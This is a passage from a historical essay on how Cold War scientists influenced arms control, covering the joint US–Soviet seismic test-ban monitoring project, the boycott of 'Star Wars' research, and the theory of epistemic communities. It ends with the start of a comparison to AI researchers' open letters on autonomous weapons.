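The critics were largely right on the last point. The Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and the American one grew for a while before declining slightly. The United States also kept deploying the multiple-warhead missiles that Rathjens had described as a response to ABM systems, even though the treaty had restricted those systems. This counts against the view that defences were driving the arms race. It does not refute the argument about crisis stability, which concerns how leaders would behave in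 an emergency rather than how many weapons they buy.

Martin thinks it implausible that the build-up would have been even faster without the treaty, given how quickly Soviet forces were already growing. The United States had no plan to defend itself against a full Soviet attack, and the Soviet Union seems to have been pessimistic about its own systems, so the treaty mostly prevented deployments that neither country was about to make. She does not fault the scientists for this. When they took up the issue in the 1960s, both countries were working on ABM systems, and either might have built one that alarmed the other.

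The treaty lasted thirty years. William Burr wrote in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001) that President George W. Bush's administration considered a national missile defence essential and meant to do away with the treaty's strict limits on research, development and deployment. The United States withdrew in 2002.

The treaty's main benefit was probably diplomatic. The two 1972 agreements were the first in which the superpowers limited their strategic weapons, and many accounts credit them with making later negotiations easier and improving relations during the 1970s. Both governments had at least claimed to accept that missile defences could be destabilising, which gave each a somewhat clearer idea of what the other wanted. The National Institute for Public Policy also calls it a fallacy to believe that arms control improves political relations by itself. The 1972 agreements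 cannot show whether it does, because Brezhnev and Nixon already wanted better relations when they signed them.

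## Scientists against nuclear tests and "Star Wars" in the 1980s

In March 1983, almost eleven years after the ABM Treaty, President Ronald Reagan reopened the argument about missile defence by announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a shield against Soviet missiles that critics nicknamed "Star Wars". His administration also opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, which every president from Eisenhower to Carter had at least formally sought. Soviet and American scientists who disliked these policies kept meeting privately, as they had in the 1960s. Some of them also built their own monitoring system to show that governments could verify a test ban, and thousands of American researchers promised not to take SDI money.

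### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Underground tests had remained legal after 1963 partly because the two governments could not agree on how to detect them. On 6 August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, citing doubts about verification among other reasons.

Yevgeny Velikhov was well placed to answer those doubts. He was a fusion physicist, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee on advanced weapons. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues write in *An appreciation* (2025) that around 1980 he helped review a Soviet plan for orbiting interceptors, which the reviewers rejected as too costly and vulnerable. In December 1984 he accompanied Gorbachev to London, and von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran write in *How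 Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026) that he became a close adviser after the trip. Gorbachev took power the following March.

At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov proposed a privately funded laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. He told von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already working on a similar idea, which he presented at a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986. Velikhov obtained his government's approval, and on 28 May the Academy and the NRDC agreed to set up jointly staffed stations around the main test site in each country.

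The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first station began operating on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million, which made this the largest project the group had undertaken.

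Approval came quickly despite considerable resistance in Moscow. *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a history from the Soviet partner institute, reports that the defence ministry and the ministry responsible for nuclear weapons both opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests. Members of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, also objected strongly to opening up without an equal American concession. Velikhov could overcome this opposition because he had influence with Gorbachev, who wanted to show that he was serious about arms control. The party instructed its propaganda department to promote the project with an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and television pictures from a station. One American seismologist told the Los Angeles Times, in *UC San Diego Seismologists*, that he strongly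 suspected the Soviets had more than scientific motives, but he thought the experiments would still be valuable.

The publicity worked in Washington too. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the first seismogram from Kazakhstan on the floor of the House of Representatives. The House then voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, provided the Soviet Union kept to its own moratorium. The House had never before passed a binding halt to testing. The NRDC said several influential moderates had seen the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. That is plausible, though the Chernobyl reactor disaster in April and a year without Soviet tests had also strengthened the case for a ban. Congressional leaders dropped the cut-off in negotiations with the Senate, days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland in October.

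The Reagan administration made the American half of the project harder. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) complained that the administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method for measuring large explosions. CORRTEX measures the speed of the shock wave with a cable close to the explosion. It does not work well below about 75 kilotons, so it was more useful for verifying a limit on large tests than a ban. The Soviet side refused the condition. Its seismologists got seven days in the United States and, while in California, chose the Nevada sites using slides, maps and rock samples.

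### What the stations proved

By then, telling a small Soviet nuclear test from an earthquake or a mining blast was harder than detecting it. In July 1985 an array of seismometers in Norway had clearly recorded a quarter-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk, 3,800 kilometres away. Stations inside the Soviet Union could help seismologists make the distinction. Seismologists also had to allow for cheating. A government might muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the waves that reach distant instruments.

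The new stations could record high-frequency waves, which a cavity muffles less than low-frequency ones. In an American experiment in 1966, a cavity in a Mississippi salt deposit weakened low-frequency waves about sixtyfold and high-frequency waves by less. Theory had predicted a two-hundredfold reduction at low frequencies. If high-frequency waves also travelled far enough through the rock, a modest number of stations might detect a muffled test.

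To find out, the joint team set off three chemical explosions in Kazakhstan in September 1987. A station 255 kilometres (158 miles) away clearly recorded a 10-ton explosion, less than a thousandth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time. The granite carried high-frequency waves at least 400 miles. When the team repeated the experiment in Nevada in 1988, the rock there was more fractured, which limited detection to about 250 miles. Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*) that the Soviets would therefore have more trouble monitoring a ban than the Americans would.

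The stations also helped with a dispute over Soviet compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. American officials estimated the size of a Soviet explosion from the strength of its seismic waves, using experience from Nevada. But the rock deep under the Kazakh site absorbs less of the energy, so a Soviet test looks larger from a distance than an American test of the same size. Waves lose the same amount of energy in either direction between the two sites, so stations in Kazakhstan could measure the loss by recording American tests, whose size the US government knew. Cochran said the preliminary data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

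However, the stations could not record Soviet nuclear tests. Gorbachev's moratorium ended in February 1987, and his government insisted that the stations be switched off around each test. An officer flew in a few days before to seal the instruments and another returned afterwards, but the American team took so long to get back to each station that the instruments were off about half the time in the first weeks. Cochran argued that this did not matter much, because the project was meant to show that nobody could test in secret, and the Soviet government now announced its tests to the NRDC in advance. He was right about the purpose, but a real treaty could not have let the country under inspection switch off the instruments.

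Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the evidence in 1988. In its *Executive Summary*, it found that seismologists agreed high-frequency data were useful but disagreed about how much the data would improve monitoring, because results from one test site might not hold for the whole Soviet Union. It added that some explosions will always be too small for a network to identify with confidence. Whether a ban is verifiable therefore depends on how much undetected cheating a government will risk, which seismologists cannot decide for it.

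The project proved that the Soviet Union would admit foreign instruments and that private scientists from both countries could operate them. This removed a standard objection to a ban, but the Reagan administration had others. Officials wanted to go on testing, however well a ban could be monitored, because the American weapons laboratories were using tests to develop new weapons. These included lasers powered by nuclear explosions, which the administration hoped to use in SDI.

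Amramina and Pilipenko nevertheless treat the project as an example of scientists achieving what politicians could not. Politicians and protesters played a larger part in later events than this suggests. By September 1987 the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests since ending its moratorium. Von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, attributes the closure of the Semipalatinsk site to public anger in Kazakhstan, which grew after an underground test leaked in February 1989. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, and a year later Congress forced a reluctant President George H. W. Bush to suspend American tests.

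Scientists did influence the final decision, this time as advisers. In 1993 the weapons laboratories asked the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve 15 last tests. She invited outside experts, including von Hippel and the retired weapons scientist Ray Kidder, to question the laboratories. Both men doubted that the tests were necessary. As von Hippel remembers it, one laboratory director then said in effect that the laboratories could accept a halt if they got as much money for not testing as for testing. O'Leary rejected the tests, President Clinton supported her, and the laboratories got a large new research programme. The negotiations that followed produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force.

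### The pledge against SDI money

SDI was an easier target for a boycott than a finished weapon would have been. The historian Rebecca Slayton notes in *Discursive Choices* that Reagan's vision led to a greatly expanded research and development programme but never to a working system. The programme's managers wanted universities to take part, so scientists could oppose it by declining the grants.

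In 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. The signatories argued that a reliable shield for the population was not feasible and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race. By May 1986 the organisers had about 6,500 signatures from academic scientists and engineers, many of them graduate students. More than half of the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments had signed.

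An impressive number of academic physicists joined the boycott of SDI research, given how heavily their profession relied on government grants, and this made it difficult for the administration to claim their support. The boycott did not deprive the programme of researchers. The SDI office said it still received far more proposals than it could fund, and most of its money went to weapons laboratories and defence contractors. Congress regularly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, but its budget still rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987. The boycott may have encouraged Congress to cut Reagan's requests, but so did the federal deficit and worries about the ABM Treaty, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

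After Reagan left office, George H. W. Bush kept a smaller version of SDI, and the Clinton administration ended the programme under that name in 1993. Von Hippel and colleagues therefore simplify a little when they write in their tribute to Velikhov that the United States quietly abandoned SDI after Reagan left. By 1993 the pledge was about eight years old, and the Soviet Union had dissolved, largely removing the threat that had justified the shield.

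### Parnas and the software

Computer scientists had a more specific objection. In 1985 the SDI office asked nine of them to join a panel, at $1,000 a day each, on the computers that would manage a battle against incoming missiles (*Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, New York Times, 1985). David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned on 28 June, saying the task was impossible. He had advised the US Naval Research Laboratory since 1972, so he was hard to dismiss as an opponent of all military work.

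Parnas attached eight short essays to his letter and later published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He began his argument by contrasting software with most other engineering. An engineer who tests a beam under two loads can usually predict how it will behave under a load in between, because a small change in load causes a small change in the beam. A program can pass two tests and fail completely on a case between them because of one wrong instruction. Programmers cannot test every case in a large program, so they find many serious errors only when people start using it, and correct them over months or years.

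Nobody could test a missile shield against a full nuclear attack under realistic conditions. Its software would have to pick out warheads among decoys that its designers had never seen, using a network of computers that the enemy was trying to destroy. In a real attack, the programmers would have minutes to find and fix a mistake.

To undermine Reagan's promise to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", Parnas needed only to show that nobody could have good grounds for relying on the shield, not that it would fail. A president who could not rely on the shield would keep the missiles. Even an unreliable shield could feed an arms race, as scientists had argued in the 1960s. Parnas told a congressional committee that December that the software would be vulnerable to catastrophic failure and that "we cannot trust it", according to Gordon (1985), in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*.

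Some of his colleagues thought he had given up too early. They told the Los Angeles Times (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*) that the concept was still undeveloped and that the panel existed to find problems and try to solve them. Charles Seitz, another member, said there were other opinions.

The Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) gave the panel's fuller answer. It concluded that technology developed over the next several years could make the software possible, but only if designers planned the whole system around it rather than choosing the weapons first and leaving the programming until last. The group recommended dividing the shield into parts that needed little coordination, so that one part could fail without bringing down the rest and engineers could learn something about the whole by testing the parts separately.

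This is a good reply to the charge that the program would be too large and tangled to understand, but a much weaker reply to Parnas's point about realistic tests. Designers would still have to guess what tactics each part would face, and parts running the same software could all make the same mistake at once. Supporters also compared the shield with the telephone network, which was enormous and kept working when pieces of it broke, but telephone engineers had decades of ordinary calls to learn from.

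Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility helped bring this dispute to the public. Computer scientists in Palo Alto, California, had founded the group in the early 1980s because they feared that governments would trust computers too much in decisions about nuclear war. In 1985 it helped organise a debate on SDI computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with Parnas and Seitz on opposite sides. Jacky, who covered the debate for the group's newsletter, recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the national press reported it. The group's members mainly offered expertise. Few politicians or physicists knew much about software reliability, and the group could explain why money and faster computers might not solve the problem.

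Parnas's essays reached the White House. The Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* lists them among the papers of Jack Matlock, a member of the National Security Council staff. The list does not show whether they changed anyone's mind, and the administration continued with SDI.

Doubts about SDI may have had more effect in Moscow. Gorbachev had refused to make deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless the United States kept to the ABM Treaty. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, argued against this condition in an April 1985 talk to Soviet colleagues, which Evangelista quotes. He said that if both sides began to disarm, Americans would lose interest in Star Wars. Andrei Sakharov made a similar case at a forum in Moscow in February 1987, soon after Gorbachev released him from internal exile. He called space weapons a "Maginot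 Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940, and urged the leadership to drop its condition.

Velikhov had been telling Gorbachev much the same thing. Von Hippel and colleagues believe that Sakharov's public argument, which nobody effectively rebutted, helped to persuade the Politburo. They knew and admired the people involved, so their account is informed but sympathetic. It also concerns the technical and political case against SDI, and there is no sign that the American boycott itself influenced Soviet policy.

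### What each approach needed

The seismic project needed a leader who wanted it to succeed. Gorbachev overruled his own military to let the Americans in, and it is hard to imagine Brezhnev doing so. People could also check the project's claim, since congressmen could travel to Kazakhstan, watch an explosion and see whether the instruments recorded it. Even so, testing continued until Congress and a later president were willing to stop it.

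Parnas had neither advantage, because the administration was committed to SDI and he argued that nobody could carry out the decisive test. Experts could therefore keep disagreeing with him without any experiment proving them wrong, and officials could choose the advice they preferred.

The signatories could boycott SDI without persuading the government, but they had to give up money. A tenured physics professor with a grant from a civilian agency could do this with little financial loss. It was harder for computer scientists, since the Pentagon paid for much of their research, and for graduate students whose supervisors depended on military contracts. Employees of the weapons laboratories and defence companies would have had to risk their jobs. These employees did most of the work on SDI, so the programme could continue without the people who found it easiest to refuse.

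## The theory of epistemic communities, 1992–2013

By the early 1990s political scientists had collected several cases in which experts seemed to have changed what governments wanted, and the case of the nuclear scientists was among the best known. Peter Haas (1992) offered a general explanation in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He and the other contributors applied it to whaling, food aid, the ozone layer and nuclear arms control, among other subjects.

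### Haas's definition

Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy in it. The members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs, about what produces a problem and what a given policy would do about it;
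- tests of validity, meaning standards for judging evidence and arguments in their field;
- a policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems they work on because they think solving them will make people better off.

The American scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1960s fit the definition of an epistemic community fairly well. They wanted to prevent nuclear war, and they agreed that defending cities would be destabilising. They judged such claims partly by calculating how many warheads would survive an attack and get through the other side's defences. Their policy goal was a limit on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems.

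Haas did not require the shared beliefs to be true. He wrote that knowledge is "only accepted belief, not correct belief", although he thought beliefs might become more accurate over time as experts tested them against one another. He was studying experts' political influence, not the quality of their advice. So even if the scientists persuaded both governments that missile defences were destabilising, their success would not show that they were right.

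The definition also distinguishes epistemic communities from other groups that try to influence policy. Haas compared them with professions, interest groups, social movements and government agencies. He did not discuss trade unions, but his criteria are easy to extend to them.

| Group | What its members share | Main source of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy goal | Recognised expertise |
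| Profession | Training and methods, but not necessarily a policy goal | Recognised expertise |
| Interest group | A material interest or a demand | Money, votes and lobbying |
| Advocacy network | Values, but not necessarily causal beliefs | Publicity and moral pressure |
| Trade union | An interest in pay and working conditions | The ability to withhold labour |

Physicists belong to one profession but can disagree about policy. In the 1980s, some worked on SDI while others campaigned against it. A group within a profession can be an epistemic community if its members share a policy goal as well as a method. Haas gave Keynesian economists as an example.

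Haas distinguished an epistemic community from an interest group by what its members would do if the evidence turned against them. He expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate and an interest group to carry on. In the whaling case, the debate included whale scientists, industry managers and environmental campaigners. If the managers learned that whales were scarcer than they had thought, they would still have a business to protect.

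This test is hard to use. Haas also wrote that the ties within a community strengthen its members' commitment and discourage them from recanting. If so, a close-knit group of experts may be slow to admit that the evidence has changed, and it will look much like an interest group to outsiders.

A trade union can win a dispute with managers who reject its members' views if the members stop work and the employer cannot replace them. The scientists who pledged to refuse SDI money used this kind of influence as well as their expertise. They argued that the missile shield would not work, which could persuade anyone who respected physicists. They also refused to do the research, but that could stop the programme only if it needed them in particular, and mostly it did not.

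### Why governments turn to experts

Haas thought that governments often do not know what their interests are on complicated technical questions, although many theories of international relations assume that they do. Suppose a Soviet leader wants his country to be safe and assumes that interceptors around Moscow will help. If scientists convince him that the interceptors will make war more likely, he may decide that limiting them is in his country's interest, even though his goal has not changed.

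Intelligence officers could tell this leader roughly how many missiles the Americans had, but they could not tell him from experience how two countries with missile defences would behave in a crisis, because no such crisis had happened. Haas argued that this kind of uncertainty creates a demand for experts. A government's success depends on what other governments choose, and it can only partly estimate the consequences of its own choices, so it needs experts to explain how the parts of the problem affect one another. Their explanation is an interpretation, and it influences which policies seem worth considering.

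Leaders may not realise how little they understand. According to Haas, it often takes a crisis to make them seek new advisers, though a scientific finding can sometimes cause the shock. In a crisis, experts also face less competition for influence, because politicians can no longer tell which position will help them keep power and the usual procedures may stop working. Experts who then get posts in ministries or international bodies can make their influence last. The number of such posts rose as governments grew. The US government employed about 124,000 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,000 in 1983.

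The contributors to the special issue disagreed about how far leaders defer to experts. Some expected leaders to follow whoever gave credible advice. Others expected them to accept only advice that served their existing aims, which is close to what Gottstein and Matz say about politicians. Haas accepted that officials sometimes consult experts to justify a decision or to share the blame if it goes wrong, but he added that such experts may still move policy in a direction the officials did not intend.

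He also acknowledged that earlier studies of scientists' effect on American policy had found, at best, slight and temporary influence. When experts split into factions, politicians tended to settle the dispute on political grounds. One contributor, John Ikenberry, studied the economic settlement that Britain and the United States negotiated after the Second World War, and found that experts could reach agreement only on subjects removed from the main political struggle. Nuclear weapons were never such a subject, so this evidence suggests that experts were unlikely to succeed in arms control.

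### How arms control became American policy

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), in the same special issue, argues that experts did succeed there. In his framework, which he borrowed from evolution, experts produce new ideas, a government selects some of them, institutions retain those, and the selected ideas then spread to other countries.

The ideas came mainly from two groups of Americans. One group was physicists who had worked in the wartime laboratories and discussed nuclear policy in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In the late 1940s they had mostly hoped for international control of atomic energy. By May 1956 the *Bulletin* was publishing articles such as "Design for Deterrence", on how to live with the weapons more safely.

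The other group consisted largely of economists and mathematicians around the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling used ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their work supplied the argument about crisis stability, which implied that the United States would be safer if Soviet forces could also survive an attack. Most senior officers found this odd because it seemed to mean they should not aim at Soviet missiles or, perhaps, defend American cities.

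Some scientists reached similar conclusions through government work. Jerome Wiesner was staff director of the Gaither study, a 1957 review of how to protect the country from nuclear attack. He later wrote that the study had convinced him nobody could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war, and that he took up disarmament soon afterwards.

The two groups met at the Harvard and MIT seminar that Doty, Wiesner, Schelling and Kissinger attended around 1960. In autumn 1960 *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published a special issue on arms control. The publishers rushed out an enlarged version, edited by the strategist Donald Brennan, as a book in early 1961. It sold 20,000 copies and went into a second printing, which was unheard of for such a specialised work. Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* and Hedley Bull's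 *The Control of the Arms Race* also appeared in 1961.

The timing was fortunate, because John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. Wiesner became his science adviser, Carl Kaysen joined the White House staff, and the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, brought RAND analysts into the Pentagon. That September the government created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Within about a year of the *Daedalus* issue, people who had developed the theory were advising the officials who would apply it, or had become officials themselves.

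Officials did not apply it consistently. The Kennedy administration built many missiles, and in 1967 McNamara announced a limited American missile defence system called Sentinel, although he had argued against missile defence to Kosygin that summer. Sentinel was planned to have fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. In 1969 President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile bases.

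By then the theory had become part of routine government work. Schelling told a congressional committee in March 1969 that the vulnerability of retaliatory weapons had become the main criterion both for choosing a weapon and for designing an agreement with the Soviet Union. He attributed this partly to technology and partly to a decade of "thinking and talking and writing and holding hearings and preparing budget justifications". Schelling was describing the success of his own ideas, so he was not a neutral witness. But his list describes well how an idea can outlast the administration that first adopted it, as officials keep using it day to day and their successors inherit the paperwork.

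The spread to the Soviet Union took longer. At East–West technical talks in the late 1950s, Western delegates often said they should be able to convince the other side by logical argument, but they failed. In the early 1960s, RAND analysts found that Soviet military planners had no interest in this technical approach to arms control. Adler traces the later change to Pugwash, Doty's study group and other contacts, but he also lists Soviet reasons that had little to do with ideas, such as the American lead in technology and the wish to save money. His account of the Soviet decision therefore has the same weakness as Evangelista's account of the ABM Treaty.

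Adler differs from Evangelista mainly in giving more weight to an American group whose ideas the government chose as its basis for negotiation. On his account, the scientists' most important meetings took place in Massachusetts and Washington, and the talks with Soviet colleagues helped spread a policy that already had a powerful sponsor. The accounts are factually compatible, but experts hoping to repeat the success would draw different lessons from them.

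### How much experts have to agree

Adler found that the arms control community was a collection of factions that shared some views and opposed the same rivals. One set of rivals believed that the United States could fight and win a nuclear war. William Borden had argued in 1946 that nuclear powers would spare each other's cities and fire at military targets. Rivals at the other extreme wanted total disarmament or a world government.

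The factions had different long-term aims. Many scientists favoured disarmament and supported arms control as a temporary measure, while strategists such as Schelling expected deterrence to last and wanted to make it safer. They could work together because both wanted the same next step, an agreement that made war less likely.

This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Haas's definition, which requires shared values and causal beliefs. But if any alliance of experts with a common opponent counts as an epistemic community, the term becomes hard to distinguish from an ordinary political coalition. A better reading is that members must agree about the policy in question and the main reason it would work, but can disagree about what should follow.

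Even that much agreement may not last. Wohlstetter, who had done as much as anyone to make people worry about vulnerable weapons, supported Safeguard because it would protect missile bases. Brennan, the editor of the *Daedalus* book, also came to favour missile defence. Wiesner and many of the physicists opposed Safeguard, and each side published a book of essays in 1969. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported ABM systems, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence were against them. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to block Safeguard, and the programme went ahead.

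### Open and centralised states

Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) holds that the same expert argument can succeed in one country and fail in another because their governments work differently. It compares Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence before and after the political changes that began in 1989.

Evangelista cites documents from the Communist Party's archive that show how much control the old system kept. On 5 January 1960 Rotblat wrote to Aleksandr Topchiev to propose a Pugwash meeting in Geneva that might help with technical disagreements in the test ban talks. An American scientist could simply have accepted such an invitation, but three weeks later the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences asked the party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation. The request went before the party Secretariat on 23 February.

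But a Soviet scientist who did reach the top leaders needed to convince very few people, as Velikhov's success with the seismometers showed. An American scientist could testify to Congress, write for newspapers and brief officials, but his opponents could do the same.

After 1989 Soviet politics opened up, and Evangelista found that foreign and domestic campaigners for arms control became freer to promote their policies but less effective at getting governments to carry them out. They had to persuade more people, and the leader's support was no longer enough. In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin proposed that Russia and the United States build a global missile defence together, only a few years after Soviet physicists had helped make opposition to such systems official policy.

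Efforts to end nuclear testing went better. Russia kept to the moratorium Gorbachev had announced in 1991 and ratified the test ban treaty in 2000, although it withdrew its ratification in 2023. So opening up a political system does not undo everything scientists achieved under the old one.

The American record does suggest that victories in an open state are easy to reverse. The ABM Treaty allowed either party to withdraw with six months' notice, and a president who disagreed with the scientists eventually did so. But influence through a single leader can also disappear when he leaves power, and the treaty lasted thirty years, outliving the Soviet system that had supposedly made the scientists' influence decisive.

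### Conditions for influence

In 2013 the political scientist Mai'a Cross reviewed two decades of research and drew together the conditions under which expert communities had been most persuasive. Haydn Belfield later used her list to assess AI researchers. The conditions fall into five groups:

- The issue is new or complex, or decision-makers are unhappy with existing policy.
- The experts have access to the decision-makers who matter and can anticipate what other players will do.
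- They get involved early, when people are still setting the terms of the debate.
- They share professional norms and high status, and are more cohesive than their competitors.
- They have respected data, preferably quantitative, and goals that fit the norms of existing institutions.

Cross particularly emphasised cohesion. She also objected to the common assumption that only scientists can form an epistemic community, because diplomats or military officers may have equally specialised knowledge and equally strong professional ties.

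Early arms control met most of these conditions. The subject was new, Kennedy's officials wanted alternatives to the policies they had inherited, and the experts had access before the government had fixed its position. The goal also suited existing institutions, because it let the armed forces keep their weapons. The scientists who opposed SDI were cohesive and had high status, but Reagan had already announced the programme and they had little access to him.

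The list is more useful for finding a weakness in a campaign than for predicting whether it will succeed. It leaves open how many of the conditions are necessary and whether plenty of one can make up for a lack of another. In hindsight, one condition or another will appear to explain almost any outcome.

### Knowledge, power and independence

A common criticism is that scholars who use this theory mistake the effects of power for the effects of knowledge. Governments may promote experts whose views suit them, and those experts will then appear to have influenced the policy. Karen Litfin made a related argument in her 1994 book on the ozone negotiations. She argued that people with different interests framed and interpreted the same findings differently, so science did not settle the matter as a neutral body of facts.

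Haas had already accepted that funding, careers and wider social pressures affect what experts study and conclude, but he thought it went too far to treat their advice as merely a cover for economic interests. His best evidence was the ozone case, in which atmospheric scientists employed by industry stood by their conclusions even though these went against their company's immediate economic needs. The case shows that employment need not decide what an expert believes, but not how often employees resist such pressure or what happens when a company can prevent them from publishing.

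The American arms control experts were insiders. Adler's own sources, including the historian Gregg Herken's *Counsels of War*, describe people who moved repeatedly between universities and defence work. Experience in a wartime laboratory or a military summer study helped qualify them to advise the government. For one of these studies, Project Charles, the military recruited twenty or more physicists from MIT to work on air defence. The physicists concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should do so promptly. Hans Bethe, George Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and Herbert York, who all became prominent critics of missile defence, sat on President Eisenhower's first Science Advisory Committee.

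More recently, the historian Benjamin Wilson has argued that scientists who set out to control the arms race ended up serving the military-industrial complex. The theory of stability offers some support for this view, since it gave the armed forces a good reason to buy submarines and other weapons that could survive an attack, and it never required either side to give up its arsenal.

A defender of Haas can reply that the theory expects experts to gain influence by taking government posts. That is fair, but it makes their independence harder to establish, and advisers who only recommend what their employers already want have no real influence. Opposition to missile defence is useful evidence here because it put several advisers in conflict with the government they served. These scientists were independent enough to disagree, but they lacked the power to keep their access when they did. Nixon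 abolished the Science Advisory Committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed his policies on missile defence and supersonic aircraft.

### The problem of studying successes

Scholars have mostly written about experts who seem to have got what they wanted, so it is hard to know how often experts fail or whether the successful ones did anything differently. Haas asked contributors to compare countries where experts had been active with countries where they had not, and to track officials' beliefs over time. Evangelista set out to compare cases with and without contact between scientists, and cases where Soviet policy did and did not become more moderate. These comparisons are better evidence than a single famous case, but they can seldom isolate the experts' effect because governments differ in so many other ways.

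Expert agreement can also lead governments away from cooperation. Haas mentions attempts to manage international commodity markets, which collapsed after new research indicated that not all of the countries would gain from them. The experts may have had great influence in such a case, but anyone looking only for treaties would miss it.

Nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia in the 1990s is a harder case for the theory than the ABM Treaty. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of the scientists and strategists behind this cooperation, describes three types of joint programme on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The programmes looked promising, but many eventually faltered. In most explanations, the causes are high-level politics and changing national interests.

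In theory, the experts had nearly everything they needed to influence policy. The collapse of the Soviet Union had created great uncertainty about the safety of its nuclear weapons and materials, and scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories could now work together directly. Some of their ideas were very successful. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, proposed in the *New York Times* that the United States buy uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads and use it as reactor fuel. The American and Russian governments signed an agreement in 1993, and over the next twenty years Russia converted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into fuel for American power stations.

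Neff's plan also paid Russia billions of dollars and supplied American utilities with fuel they wanted. Programmes without such a strong commercial interest were easier to stop. The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which began in 1998, tried to create civilian jobs in Russia's closed weapons towns. In 2003 the two governments let the agreement behind it lapse in a dispute over legal liability, although nobody had refuted the case for helping unemployed weapons scientists. Experts had helped start the programme, but keeping it going depended on officials who had other priorities.

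## How the model was carried over to AI, 2015–2022

In January 2015 AI researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss how to make AI safe and beneficial. More than 8,000 people signed the open letter that followed, which called for research on the problem and came with a list of priorities. Over the next three years researchers issued more public statements, several about weapons, and observers began to compare them with the nuclear scientists of the Cold War. AI policy scholars then used Adler's history and the theory of epistemic communities to ask whether AI researchers could influence governments in the same way.

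### Letters, principles and a boycott

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, organised the Puerto Rico meeting. That July it helped to organise a letter on autonomous weapons, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

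The researchers made the nuclear comparison themselves in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). They repeated a description of autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, and said such weapons were feasible within years. They also noted that most physicists had supported the treaties banning blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space.

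Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people had signed at the launch. The total later passed 34,000. The letter showed that an opinion was widespread in a profession, whereas the Russell–Einstein Manifesto had relied on the eminence of a few signatories. In this respect the letter was more like the physicists' pledge to refuse SDI money, but it asked less of its signatories, who did not have to give up any funding.

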